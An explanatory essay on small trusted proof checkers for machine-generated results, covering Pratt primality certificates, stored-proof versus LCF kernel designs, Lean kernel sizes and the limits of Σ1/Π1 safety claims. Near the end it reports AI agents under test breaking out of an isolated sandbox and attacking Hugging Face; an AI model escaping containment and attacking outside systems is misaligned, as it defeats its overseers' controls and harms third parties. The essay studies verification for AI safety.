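# Small trusted checkers for machine-generated results, and the AI safety claims they can and cannot certify

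## How a small checker can vouch for a large generator

A proof checker is a program that reads a claim and the evidence for it, then accepts or rejects the evidence. Mathematicians use proof checkers to confirm long proofs, and engineers use them to confirm properties of chips and software. They are now also useful for checking the work of AI models, which write proofs and code faster than anyone can read them. For example, De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI model rewrote zlib, a data compression library, in the language of the proof system Lean, and then proved that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. People can accept that result without considering the model reliable, because they rely on a much smaller program that checked the proof.

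The *generator* searches for a result. It can be an AI model, an automatic solver or a person, and there is no limit on how large or faulty it may be. Along with the result, it produces a *certificate*, a finite object such as a pair of numbers or a written-out proof. The *checker* is a program that takes the claim and the certificate and checks, without repeating the search, whether the certificate establishes the claim. If the checker works correctly, a bad generator can waste time by producing certificates that the checker rejects, but it cannot get a false claim accepted.

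Checking each result is an alternative to proving the generator correct, which would justify trusting everything it produces. For a large program, such a proof takes a great deal of work and has to be revisited whenever the program changes. Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, runs parts of its work in parallel, a feature that had once led to an error in what it accepted. Roßkopf (2021) decided to check each finished proof separately and leave Isabelle's implementation unverified.

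### A claim that one multiplication settles

Marin Mersenne claimed in the seventeenth century that 2^67 − 1, a number of 21 digits, is prime, meaning that no whole number divides it except 1 and itself. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that Mersenne was wrong, but, as PrimePages' *193707721* records, he did so without finding any factors. These came in 1903, when Frank Cole presented the following line to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society:

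193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 2^67 − 1

Cole is said to have done the multiplication on the blackboard without a word and sat down to an ovation. The scene may have been embellished, since Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, takes it from an account that Eric Temple Bell published almost half a century later, but the arithmetic holds either way. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, uses the example to show how much harder it can be to find factors than to check them. Cole spent "three years of Sundays" finding factors that the audience could verify in a few minutes. Multiplying them by the school method takes 108 single-digit products, while finding the smaller one by trying every prime in turn would take more than ten million divisions.

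A checker's verdict does not depend on how the generator worked, or on anyone knowing how it worked. The factoring of RSA-260 in September 2026 is an example. RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two secret primes, which the company RSA Security published in 1991 as part of a challenge to code breakers. On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online that he said divides RSA-260. He said nothing about his method except for a joke about paper and pencil. Lu had run a standard factoring method on graphics processors, with AI help in adapting the software, but a reporter in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* presumed that he had tried primes at random until one worked. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) puts the computing time at about 13.5 years on a single processor. Readers could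 check the factors without knowing any of this, because Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, printed both on the day of the announcement, and a home computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second.

Other RSA challenge numbers also took far more work to factor than to check. Factoring RSA-250 took roughly 2,700 core-years, equivalent to 2,700 processor cores running for a year, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored the larger RSA-896 sixteen days after Lu's post, using the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors. Checking each result takes one multiplication.

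The multiplication shows only that these two numbers are factors of that one, and it doesn't support any wider claim about the generator. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) reports that the 270-digit record came from coordinating computing capacity and involved no new algorithm. Yet when a rumour spread in late November 2026 that AI laboratories had found a fast way to factor large numbers, some people took the recent records as a sign of it. A claim to have a fast general method would need separate evidence, such as the algorithm and a proof of its running time.

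Nobody has proved that finding a solution must take longer than checking one. The general question, known as P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It was still open on 28 November 2026, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026). Most researchers expect the answer to be no. Even if it is yes, checkers would still be useful, because a program that multiplies two factors would still be far shorter and easier to understand than a program that finds them.

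### A claim of absence needs another kind of certificate

Suppose the generator reports that a number has *no* factor below some limit. The checker now has no factors to multiply. The generator could supply a log of every division it tried, but the checker would have to repeat them all to know that the log was accurate. That is easy when the limit is one million, but no computer could finish if the limit had fifty digits. The checker needs some other finite object that proves the number has no factor below the limit.

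Pratt found a way to certify that a number p is prime, meaning that its only factors are 1 and itself. The generator supplies a number x, and the checker looks at the remainders when powers of x are divided by p. Suppose that x^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 and that no smaller positive power does. Then x shares no factor greater than 1 with p, and neither does any power of x. The first p − 1 powers all leave different remainders, so these remainders include every number from 1 to p − 1. Hence none of those numbers shares a factor greater than 1 with p, and p is prime.

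Of the smaller powers, the checker needs to test only x^((p−1)/q) for each prime q that divides p − 1, because if any smaller power left remainder 1, at least one of these would too. The certificate therefore consists of x, the primes q, and a certificate that each q is prime. These further certificates cover smaller and smaller primes, ending at 2.

Pratt wrote the method as a small system of rules. A line of the form (p, x, a) records progress towards showing that p is prime, and a is the part of p − 1 dealt with so far. Anyone may write down (p, x, 1) at the start. Rule 1 turns (p, x, a) into (p, x, q × a) if an earlier line shows q to be prime, q divides p − 1, and x^((p−1)/q) does not leave remainder 1. Rule 2 turns (p, x, p − 1) into "p is prime" if x^(p−1) leaves remainder 1. Here is the whole proof that 5 is prime:

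| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | starting line |
| 2 | 2 is prime | rule 2 on line 1: 1^1 = 1 |
| 3 | (5, 2, 1) | starting line |
| 4 | (5, 2, 2) | rule 1 on lines 3 and 2: 2^2 = 4, which is not 1 |
| 5 | (5, 2, 4) | rule 1 on lines 4 and 2: the same calculation |
| 6 | 5 is prime | rule 2 on line 5: 2^4 = 16, which leaves remainder 1 |

Six lines are a lot for the number 5, but the length grows slowly. Pratt showed that a prime p never needs more than 4 log₂ p lines, so about 1,300 lines are enough for any prime of 100 digits. Pratt's example, 474,397,531, takes 23 lines. The generator's task is again harder than the checker's, since it must factor p − 1 to find the primes q to list.

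The two kinds of certificate can be combined. Cole's multiplication, together with a Pratt certificate for each of his two numbers, proves that 2^67 − 1 has no factor between 1 and 193,707,721, because a whole number breaks into primes in only one way. The multiplication alone does not prove this, because it does not show that the two numbers are prime.

The same difference also appears outside number theory. If someone claims that something exists, the thing itself can often serve as the certificate, but a claim that no such thing exists needs an argument that covers every case. Most safety claims are of the second kind, such as the claim that no input crashes the program or that no sequence of commands opens the valve. Programs that solve logical puzzles also need such an argument when a puzzle has no solution, and they have their own certificates for this case.

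### Formal proofs and proof assistants

The table above is a *formal proof*, a finite list of statements in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an inference rule. An *axiom* is a statement that the system accepts without proof, like Pratt's starting lines. An *inference rule* is a fixed pattern for writing a new line. A familiar one lets you write "B" if you have "A" and "if A then B". A machine can check every step, since each check compares symbols or does a calculation. Proofs in journals, by contrast, skip steps the writer thinks are obvious and leave the reader to fill them in, and errors are often in those steps.

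Pratt's rules can express only statements about primes. Logicians have designed similar systems with axioms strong enough for most of mathematics and for reasoning about programs, but proofs in them are so long that hardly anyone would write one by hand. A *proof assistant* is a program that helps users write these proofs. The user, who may be a person or an AI model, gives the main steps, and automatic search fills the gaps. Only one part of the program, called the kernel, determines whether the finished proof passes.

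De Moura gives a small example from Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The user defines a number n as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, the user supplies k = 1, and Lean accepts the proof. If the user supplies k = 2 instead, Lean rejects it, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. The check is the same whether a person, a search program or an AI model proposed the value.

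The claim has to come from outside the generator, because otherwise the generator could prove something easier than what the user asked for and deliver a valid certificate for it. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a small proof program whose session keeps the user's original statement. The program prints "QED" only if the checker validates the certificate against that statement. Any bugs in the search procedures affect only whether the program finds a proof.

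### Two ways for a checker to go wrong

Logicians call a checker *sound* if it never accepts a bad certificate and *complete* if it accepts every good one. A checker can have either property without the other. For example, a checker for factorisations might compare only the last three digits of the product with those of the original number. Lu's factors of RSA-260 end in 581 and 379, whose product is 220,199, and RSA-260 does end in 199. This checker is complete because it accepts every correct factorisation, but it is worthless because it would still accept Lu's factors if somebody changed the first digit of either one. A program that rejects everything is sound but not complete, and it is no more useful.

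Wrongly accepting a certificate is worse than wrongly rejecting one. If a certificate is wrongly rejected, the generator can try again or write its proof in more detail, but a wrong acceptance leaves people relying on a false result, possibly for years. Designers therefore prioritize soundness and will give up some completeness to keep the checker simple.

Rejection is not evidence that the claim is false. For example, 7 is prime, but a Pratt certificate for 7 that uses x = 2 fails because 2^3 = 8 already leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. With x = 3, the certificate passes.

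Pratt proved, in ordinary mathematical prose, that every prime has a certificate in his system and that no composite number does. *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (Wimmer and Noschinski, 2013) formalizes both proofs in Isabelle, along with a bound on the certificate's size. These proofs cover the system's rules, but a program that applies the rules can still contain a mistake.

### What is left to trust

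The *trusted base* of a result is everything that must be correct for the accepted result to hold. Without a checker it includes the whole generator. A small checker changes the list as follows, with the factors of RSA-260 as the example:

| Item | In the example | With a small checker |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Lu's factoring software and the processors that ran it | drops out |
| Checker | a routine for multiplying long numbers | stays, but is short enough to read or rewrite |
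| Compiler, operating system and hardware under the checker | the reader's own computer | stay, though a second, different machine can repeat the check |
| Axioms and inference rules | the arithmetic of whole numbers | stay |
| Specification: the formal claim and its definitions | the 260 digits, and the meaning of "factor" | stays |
| System model: the mathematical description of the real thing | needed only for a claim about the world, such as that somebody's key uses this number | stays |

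The saving in the top row is large. Wiedijk, in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, cites a rate of about two bugs per thousand lines for production software and about 0.1 for the programs on NASA's space missions. At the higher rate, a million-line generator would contain about 2,000 bugs and a 500-line checker would contain one. Only the checker's bug could compromise an accepted result, so the checker deserves far more scrutiny per line than the generator.

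A smaller checker does not help with the bottom rows of the table. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, which deals with programs that come with a proof of their own safety, Appel, Michael and colleagues count the logic and the definition of "safe" as part of the trusted base, along with the checker. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, regards wrong definitions and wrongly stated theorems as the most important danger that remains after a full check. He thinks mathematicians suffer from it less because they mostly use existing definitions. The danger is serious for claims about the real world, because a formal definition never matches real conditions exactly.

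The zlib proof shows why a reader has to check exactly what a theorem states. De Moura's slides describe the code as proved correct "for every possible input", but the theorem printed on a later slide covers only data of less than 1,073,741,824 bytes. It also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so a pair of programs that left the data unchanged would satisfy it. The AI's version passed the library's ordinary tests, so there is no reason to think it does this, but the checker played no part in ruling it out. De Moura writes that reading the formal specification and agreeing that it is what one meant "remains the human job".

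Anyone who wants to use small checkers on AI systems or their output therefore has to answer two questions. The first is how reliable these checkers have proved, since people wrote them and a single error may let a falsehood through. The second is which claims about AI systems people can state precisely enough for a checker to test. Engineers know how to formally state "this program never writes outside its own memory", but there is no agreed formal statement of "this model does not intend to deceive its users".

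## Two designs for a proof checker: stored proofs and protected theorems

A proof assistant can have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and its designer must ensure that none of it can bypass the kernel. Two established designs do this. One stores every proof in full so that any small program can check it later. The other discards the proof but uses the programming language to prevent all code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. A very small logic is enough to show how both work.

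### A logic with three rules

Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* lists a complete set of rules for ordinary mathematical logic, in the form Gerhard Gentzen gave them in 1934. Three of those rules, slightly adapted, cover reasoning with "if … then". Here A → B means "if A then B", and Γ ⊢ B means "B follows from the assumptions in the list Γ".

- *Assume*: for any statement A, write A ⊢ A.
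- *Apply*: from Γ ⊢ A → B and Δ ⊢ A, write Γ, Δ ⊢ B.
- *Discharge*: from Γ ⊢ B, remove A from the list Γ and write A → B on the right.

Here is a proof that if A holds, and A implies B, then B holds:

| Line | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | assume A | A ⊢ A |
| 2 | assume A → B | A → B ⊢ A → B |
| 3 | apply line 2 to line 1 | A → B, A ⊢ B |
| 4 | discharge A → B from line 3 | A ⊢ (A → B) → B |
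| 5 | discharge A from line 4 | ⊢ A → ((A → B) → B) |

Line 5 has nothing to the left of ⊢, so it holds without assumptions. The only step that could go wrong is line 3, where the checker has to confirm that the part of line 2 before the arrow is the same statement as the conclusion of line 1.

Now suppose somebody argues that it has rained because the street is wet, and if it has rained, the street is wet. They are trying to derive A from A → B and B. *Apply* is the only rule that takes an implication apart, and it needs a line that concludes A. The other line here concludes B, so the checker rejects the step.

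### Stored proofs

According to the *aut 4.1 manual*, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath around 1967 as a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn explains that Automath treats proofs as objects, just like numbers. Every object has a type. The type of 3 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is "proof of" the statement it proves. A proof of A → B is then a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

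With this idea, the five lines above become a single expression, or *term*:

`fun x : A, fun f : A → B, f x`

The term takes a proof x of A and a proof f of A → B, and applies f to x. A program checks the term by working out its type, starting with its innermost parts.

1. The term introduces x with type A and f with type A → B.
2. The function f needs an input of type A, and x has that type, so f x has type B.
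3. The function that takes f and returns f x has type (A → B) → B.
4. The function that takes x and returns the function in step 3 has type A → ((A → B) → B).

The checker compares this type with the statement the user wanted to prove, and accepts the proof if they match. The mistaken argument about the rain would be the term `fun y : B, fun f : A → B, f y`, offered as a proof of B → ((A → B) → A). It fails at step 2, because f needs an input of type A and y has type B. A compiler does the same kind of check when a programmer passes text to a function that expects a number.

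The method extends to statements about numbers. De Bruijn's example is a theorem T: if x is a real number and p(x) > 3, then q(x) < 5. As a term, T is a function with two inputs, a real number x and a proof that p(x) > 3. To conclude that q(a + b) < 5, the user supplies the number a + b and an earlier proof that p(a + b) > 3. The checker confirms the type of each input without needing to distinguish numbers from proofs. *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (Färber, 2021) sets up implication in four commands of a modern system of this kind. A fifth command proves that every statement implies itself, using a term that takes a proof and returns it unchanged.

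In the early 1970s, L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, into Automath to test whether the method worked on a realistic scale, and the system checked all of it. De Bruijn reports that the length of the formal text and the checking time grew in proportion to the length of the original, and that memory was a problem but speed never was.

Barendregt and Wiedijk named the *de Bruijn criterion* after this approach. A proof assistant meets it by "satisfying the possibility of independent checking by a small program". The proof may be megabytes long, but the program only has to check that every step follows one of a small number of rules, so a mathematician can read the program or write another one. The *aut 4.1 manual* documents a later checker for Automath, written in C. De Bruijn thought this kind of outside confirmation was worth more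 than a system's proof of its own correctness. He wrote that if we doubt a story, we should look for support from a different person, however sure the narrator is.

### Protected theorems

Robin Milner's first proof checker, Stanford LCF, ran into memory limits in 1972 because it built a data structure for each proof. Paulson recalls that the laboratory's computer, which dozens of researchers shared, could address little more than one megabyte. Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and started on a successor, Edinburgh LCF. Gordon, who joined the project, describes the solution in *From LCF to HOL*. The new system carried out each step of a proof but kept only the resulting theorems, like a lecturer who wipes the early parts of a proof off a small blackboard to make room for the rest.

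If the proof is gone, something else has to show that there was one. Milner used an *abstract data type*, a type of value whose construction is visible only inside one part of the program. For the logic above, the kernel would offer the rest of the program this:

```
type theorem
assume    : statement → theorem
apply     : theorem → theorem → theorem
discharge : statement → theorem → theorem
```

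Inside the kernel, a theorem is a list of assumptions paired with a conclusion, but the first line reveals only that the type exists. Code outside the kernel can store theorems, print them and pass them around, but it can get a new one only by calling one of the three functions. The table's five lines are now five function calls, and the program can discard each result once it has used it.

Someone could try to cheat by calling `apply` on A → B and B. The function compares A with B while the program is running, finds that they differ, and stops without returning a theorem. They could also skip the kernel and write the pair "no assumptions, B" where the program expects a theorem. The compiler rejects that program before it can run, because outside the kernel a pair is not a theorem. Milner and his colleagues designed a new programming language, ML, with strict type checking to enforce this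 protection. People now use the name *LCF design* for any system built this way, although *50 years of proof assistants* points out that Stanford LCF was not.

HOL Light, which John Harrison wrote as a simplified version of Gordon's HOL system, is the standard small example. Its kernel has ten inference rules, which the slides of the ITP School (2023) list in full. One produces ⊢ t = t for any expression t, another is the *assume* rule above, and several let the user replace equals by equals. Hurd (2011), in *necessity of the primitive inference rules*, notes that the rule that derives t = v from t = u and u = v is unnecessary because it follows from the others. The kernel also lets a user declare a new axiom, which it turns into a theorem without proof and adds to a list, so a careful reader has to check that list too.

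Everything else in HOL Light calls these functions, so users can add their own inference rules without risking soundness, as Harrison explains in *HOL Light*. In the small logic, for example, a user might write a function that takes the theorems A → B and B → C and returns A → C. It would assume A, apply both implications in turn and discharge A. If the function has a bug, it will fail or return a different theorem that still holds, because it can only make theorems by calling the original functions.

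### What each design stores, and what a sceptic must trust

| | Stored proofs (Automath, Lean) | Protected theorems (HOL Light, Isabelle) |
|---|---|---|
| What is left after a proof | a term containing every step | the theorem |
| What a sceptic must trust | the logic, and a checker that the sceptic may choose or write | the logic, the system's own kernel, and the programming language that protects it |
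| How to recheck | run another checker on the stored proof | run the whole development again, or change the kernel so that it records its steps |

The programming language matters more in the LCF design because the generator's code runs in the same program as the kernel. OCaml, the dialect of ML in which Harrison wrote HOL Light, has a function called `Obj.magic` that lets a program treat a value of one type as if it had another. Code that uses it can forge a theorem. A mathematician has no reason to do this, but a reader who accepts proof code from an untrusted AI model would have to check that the code doesn't. A checker for stored proofs can treat the generator's output as data and never run it.

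Independent rechecking used to be the expensive part of storing proofs. Färber puts the files that some proof assistants produce in the order of gigabytes. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, comes to 5.9 gigabytes and 112.1 million lines when Lean writes it out for other programs to check. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* compares the cost of checking all of it in late November 2026:

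| Checker | Processor time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| nanoda | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| nano-lean, the fastest | 63 seconds | 5.0 GB |

The times are processor instruction counts converted at a fixed rate, so they don't depend on the machine or on how many processors share the work. They are small for a library of this size. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, says it is faster than the official kernel because it has only this one job and can use plainer data structures (Bailey and Breitner 2026). The Lean Kernel Arena had five checkers in February 2026 and now compares 36, some of them variants of each other, in languages that include COBOL and the typesetting language TeX.

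A second checker should not repeat the mistakes of the first. A presentation by Lean (2026) argues that when two independent kernels disagree, they expose a bug that neither would reveal alone. But some kernels are more independent than others. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean comes directly from the official kernel's code and probably shares some of its bugs, so its agreement with that kernel is weaker evidence than nanoda's.

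Rechecking is harder in the LCF design but still possible. *The OpenTheory Standard Theory Library* describes changes to HOL Light that make it export its basic theories, and OpenTheory's version of the kernel logs each inference as it happens. The system then has to store proofs, which the LCF design otherwise avoids.

Experts disagree about whether LCF systems meet the de Bruijn criterion. Wiedijk says HOL Light and Isabelle do, because only a small part of each needs to be correct. Paulson, who wrote much of Isabelle, calls the LCF design an alternative to the criterion, because an ordinary LCF system produces nothing that an outsider could check. Paulson's reading fits the wording of the definition better. It also matters for machine-generated results, because the person who needs convincing may not want to run the system that generated them. De Bruijn had already complained of "black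 box systems" that fill a gap in a proof and discard the argument.

Paulson advocates a third option, because he doesn't think storing proofs is the answer either. He wants proofs written so that people can read them, with their structure visible and the intermediate statements spelled out. A sceptical mathematician has little reason to be impressed by an abstract data type, and an independent checker is still a lot of computer code. Unlike either kernel design, a readable proof can also expose a wrong definition, because the steps then stop following the expected line of reasoning.

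Many formal proofs are far from this ideal. Barendregt and Wiedijk give an example from Coq, a proof assistant that stores proofs. They print a proof that the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits, and remark that even a Coq specialist could not follow it without studying it closely at a computer. Longer proofs also take longer to read. Reading works best for checking definitions and the main steps, with a kernel checking the rest, and Paulson himself wants both reading and kernel checking.

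### What follows from the design alone

The case for either design is an argument by induction. If every rule leads only from valid theorems to valid theorems, and the code applies the rules correctly, then everything the kernel accepts is valid, whatever the generator does. No amount of testing can establish this for every possible generator. But the argument depends on both conditions, so Peano Lab is right to warn its students that neither architecture is automatically sound.

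If `apply` omitted one comparison and no longer checked that the second theorem matches the part before the arrow, the small kernel would accept every statement, true or false. For any statement F, a user can assume F and discharge it to get ⊢ F → F. Applying this to any other theorem would then give ⊢ F. This would happen even though the protected type still worked, and a stored-proof checker with the same omission would fail in the same way.

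The rules themselves can also be wrong. The first versions of HOL let users define a new constant by a rule that, as Gordon puts it, "seemed 'obviously correct'", until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that it could lead to a contradiction. For example, a user could define a constant c as the statement "any two things of type α are equal", where α is an unspecified type that c doesn't mention. The statement is true if α has one member and false if it has more, so c would have to be both true and false. The developers added conditions to the rule, and Andrew Pitts wrote informal proofs that the repaired rules were safe.

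Ordinary tests are not very good at finding such errors. In *Lean4Lean*, which introduces the checker of that name, Carneiro (2024) argues that soundness bugs tend to occur in cases that nobody tested because the developer never thought of them. He therefore recommends independent checkers and formal proofs about the kernel in addition to tests. All these methods are more practical when the kernel is short.

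### How large real kernels are

Published kernel sizes are hard to compare because people count different things. pqnelson's count in *HOL Light* leaves out blank lines and comments, while Debian's *fusion.ml* (2012), a packaged copy of the same kernel file, shows the length with both included. Wiedijk gives rounded figures without defining them. *The Lean Theorem Prover (system description)* counts only the first of the original kernel's two layers. For the current version of Lean, the best figure available is a guess by Floris van Doorn in *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák and van Doorn, 2025). Van Doorn put a question mark after it and explained that no hard line separates the kernel from the code around it.

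| Kernel | Lines | What the count includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light, 2016 | 396 | code only, without 128 blank lines and 148 of comments | pqnelson |
| HOL Light, 2012 | 671 | the whole file | Debian |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | not stated, older figure | Wiedijk |
| Coq | 14,000 | not stated, older figure | Wiedijk |
| Lean, original version | 6,000 | type checker, terms and environment | *The Lean Theorem Prover (system description)* |
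| Lean 4 | about 20,000 | estimate, no sharp boundary | Dvořák and van Doorn |
| nanoda and lean4lean | 6,000 to 8,000 each | includes code for displaying terms | Dvořák and van Doorn |

The two counts for HOL Light agree almost exactly once blank lines and comments are included. The rest of HOL Light in the same Debian package has nearly 350,000 lines of ML, none of which can create a theorem by itself. At Wiedijk's bug rate for production software, HOL Light's kernel would have about one bug and Lean's about 40. The true numbers are probably lower, because kernels get far more attention than ordinary software.

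Lean's kernel is larger partly because its logic requires the kernel to do more. According to Carneiro, the kernel represents statements and proofs as terms of twelve kinds, including variables, functions, applications and named constants. It also keeps a table, called the environment, of every definition and theorem accepted so far. To check a new theorem, the kernel works out the type of its proof, as in the example with f and x, and compares that type with the stated theorem. If the two match, it adds the theorem to the table.

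The comparison is the difficult part, because two types can match without looking the same. For example, a proof about 4 is also a proof about 2 + 2. The kernel has to unfold definitions and calculate to determine whether the two expressions are equal. Barendregt and Wiedijk concede that letting a checker calculate strains the requirement that it be simple, but they think it justifiable because the basic steps of computation are simple.

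Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found a Lean term for which this calculation never stops, so the kernel needs to limit how long it runs. Lean4lean stops after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for all of Mathlib. This limit makes the checker less complete but not unsound.

### Speed, convenience and a larger trusted base

Lean's kernel is also large because its developers have added features to make it fast and convenient. Carneiro writes that no soundness bugs were ever reported in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. The developers then extended the kernel for Lean 4 and introduced some bugs.

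One addition was built-in arithmetic. In Lean's logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, so 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of zero. This definition is easy to reason about but impractical for calculating with large numbers. De Bruijn mentions the product 239 × 4,649 = 1,111,111, and writing the answer this way would take over a million symbols. Lean 4's kernel stores numbers in the computer's usual binary form and uses fast native code for operations such as multiplication. That code becomes part of the trusted base, since a wrong product could make the kernel accept a false equation. A checker can avoid the extra trust by defining decimal or binary notation inside the logic and proving that the usual methods of calculation are correct, as Barendregt and Wiedijk suggest, but then every digit takes inference steps.

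*Inductive types* offer convenience as much as speed. The user lists the ways to build the members of a type, and the system supplies the principle of induction. For the natural numbers, the user lists "zero" and "successor of n", and the principle is that a property holds for every number if it holds for zero and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n. Lean's kernel generates these principles itself. In Lean 3, code outside the kernel translated complicated declarations, such as two types that refer to each other, into simple ones. The translation was slow and couldn't handle every case, so Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel.

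For HOL, Tom Melham instead wrote a tool that turns the description of such a type into basic definitions and then proves the induction principle from them through the kernel. A bug in the tool can make it fail but cannot make it prove a false principle. Convenient features can be added this way without enlarging the trusted base, which is the main reason a kernel of 400 lines can support a full proof assistant.

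However, a kernel without shortcuts is not much use for Lean's large libraries. Joachim Breitner, who runs the Lean Kernel Arena, wrote one called mini, which he describes as naive. It accepts none of the arena's invalid proofs, but it declines 45 of the 150 valid ones, including Mathlib.

*Compiled evaluation* adds the most to what a user has to trust. Some proofs depend on calculations so long that even a fast kernel cannot finish them. Lean lets a user write a program that tests a statement, prove in the kernel that the statement holds if the program returns "true", and then run a compiled version of the program outside the kernel. The kernel accepts the result without repeating the calculation.

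*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses this feature to support its claim that, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, no scheme of the standard kind multiplies two 3 × 3 matrices with fewer than 23 multiplications. The computation took about 478,000 processor-hours, and compiled code was between 100 and 1,000 times faster than the kernel would have been. Using compiled code means that a reader has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler and an arithmetic library, as well as the kernel.

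The mathematicians behind the proof demonstrated the danger with a small test case in which the compiled program came from an earlier version of the definition that the theorem was about, and Lean accepted a proof of False. To guard against such a mismatch in the real proof, they picked 744 of the computation's batches, about one percent, and reran 382 of them with Lean's interpreter, which doesn't use the separately compiled library. The interpreter was 45 to 200 times slower, so they mostly reran the smaller batches. This second check still relied on Lean's own compiler.

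De Bruijn had long before considered a computer search that finds 24,103 solutions to some problem, using a program, compiler and operating system that all have correctness proofs. He argued that there is at most a proof that the number is right *if* an ideal machine running the program gives it, so the output is not itself a proof that there are 24,103 solutions. His remedy was to have the search write out a proof that a checker could go through in the ordinary way, which is the work that compiled evaluation avoids.

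Compiled evaluation also gives up part of the benefit of stored proofs. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) relies on 25 such programs and lists everything a reader must trust, from the kernel to the native code that the programs call. External checkers such as lean4lean cannot run the 25 evaluations, and could recheck the rest of the proof only if someone entered the 25 answers as axioms. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem does show when a proof has used compiled evaluation in this way, through an entry named `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

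## What logic says an accepted proof establishes

If a kernel has no bugs and a proof uses no compiled evaluation, the kernel's acceptance establishes that the stated theorem is provable in the kernel's logic. Whether people can rely on the theorem in the real world depends on what kind of claim it makes and on conditions the kernel cannot check.

### One example or every case

Logicians use different symbols for claims that something exists and claims that something holds in every case. Take any check that a program can always finish, such as whether w divides a given number or whether w is a correct proof of a given statement. A claim that *some* w passes the check is a Σ1 claim ("sigma one"), and a claim that *every* w passes it is a Π1 claim ("pi one"). Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain that the letters come from an older notation that wrote "some" as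 a sum and "every" as a product.

One w that passes a computable check, called a *witness*, proves the Σ1 claim that some w passes. A list of passing cases proves the Π1 claim that every w passes only if the list is known to include every case.

| Claim | Form | What settles it, if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Program P has an exploit | Σ1 | an input and a number of steps after which P has broken the rule |
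| Statement S has a proof in theory T | Σ1 | the proof |
| P never breaks the rule | Π1 | an argument that covers every input and every number of steps |
| S has no proof in T | Π1 | an argument that covers every possible proof |

The first row mentions a number of steps because the check has to finish. A program can run P for a million steps and check whether P has broken the rule by then, but if it runs P until P breaks the rule, it may never stop.

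Kang and Kim use the distinction to compare two events of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. In both cases, a model proposed candidates and a program tested them. The agents searched for exploits and the mathematical model searched for proofs. Exploits and proofs are both witnesses to Σ1 claims, and both searches found them. The defenders needed a Π1 claim, that nothing could escape from the sandbox. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several weaknesses that no test had covered.

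Proofs are useful for safety because they link a Π1 claim, "P is safe", to a Σ1 claim, "there is a proof that P is safe". Because the second claim is Σ1, a generator can search for a proof and a small checker can confirm it.

### A better generator does not settle more questions

Kang and Kim prove that even a very good generator cannot, in general, settle Π1 claims by searching for a counterexample and finding none. They consider a loop in which a generator proposes candidates for a problem and a checker tests each one. The loop returns "yes" as soon as a candidate passes, and "no" when it has used up its budget of attempts, which may vary from problem to problem. Every "yes" is correct, because the candidate that passed is a witness. But if no program can decide, for every problem of this kind, whether a witness exists, then the loop returns "no" for infinitely many problems that do have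 one.

If the loop gave only finitely many wrong answers, a table could list those problems with their correct answers, and the loop could check the table before answering. The loop with the table would then be right about every problem, which contradicts the assumption that no program is. Nobody needs to know which problems belong in the table, because the contradiction follows if such a program exists at all.

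The argument assumes only that the generator is a program that always produces its next candidate, so it applies equally to a program that lists all candidates in order and to a model trained on every proof ever written. Removing the budget doesn't help. If the generator eventually produces every candidate, the loop will find a witness whenever there is one, but it will run forever when there is none.

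The proposition doesn't establish how common the wrong answers are, and infinitely many could still be a tiny share. It also doesn't limit how many more exploits or proofs a better generator can find within a given budget. Sometimes a "no" is also reliable because somebody has proved how far the search must go. For example, a composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, so a search that has tried every number in that range is complete. Without such a bound, a strong model's failure to find an exploit is evidence of safety but cannot prove it.

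### What undecidability rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there are questions of the kind the proposition assumes. In its usual modern form, the theorem is that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. Suppose there were such a program, H. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it stops exactly if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

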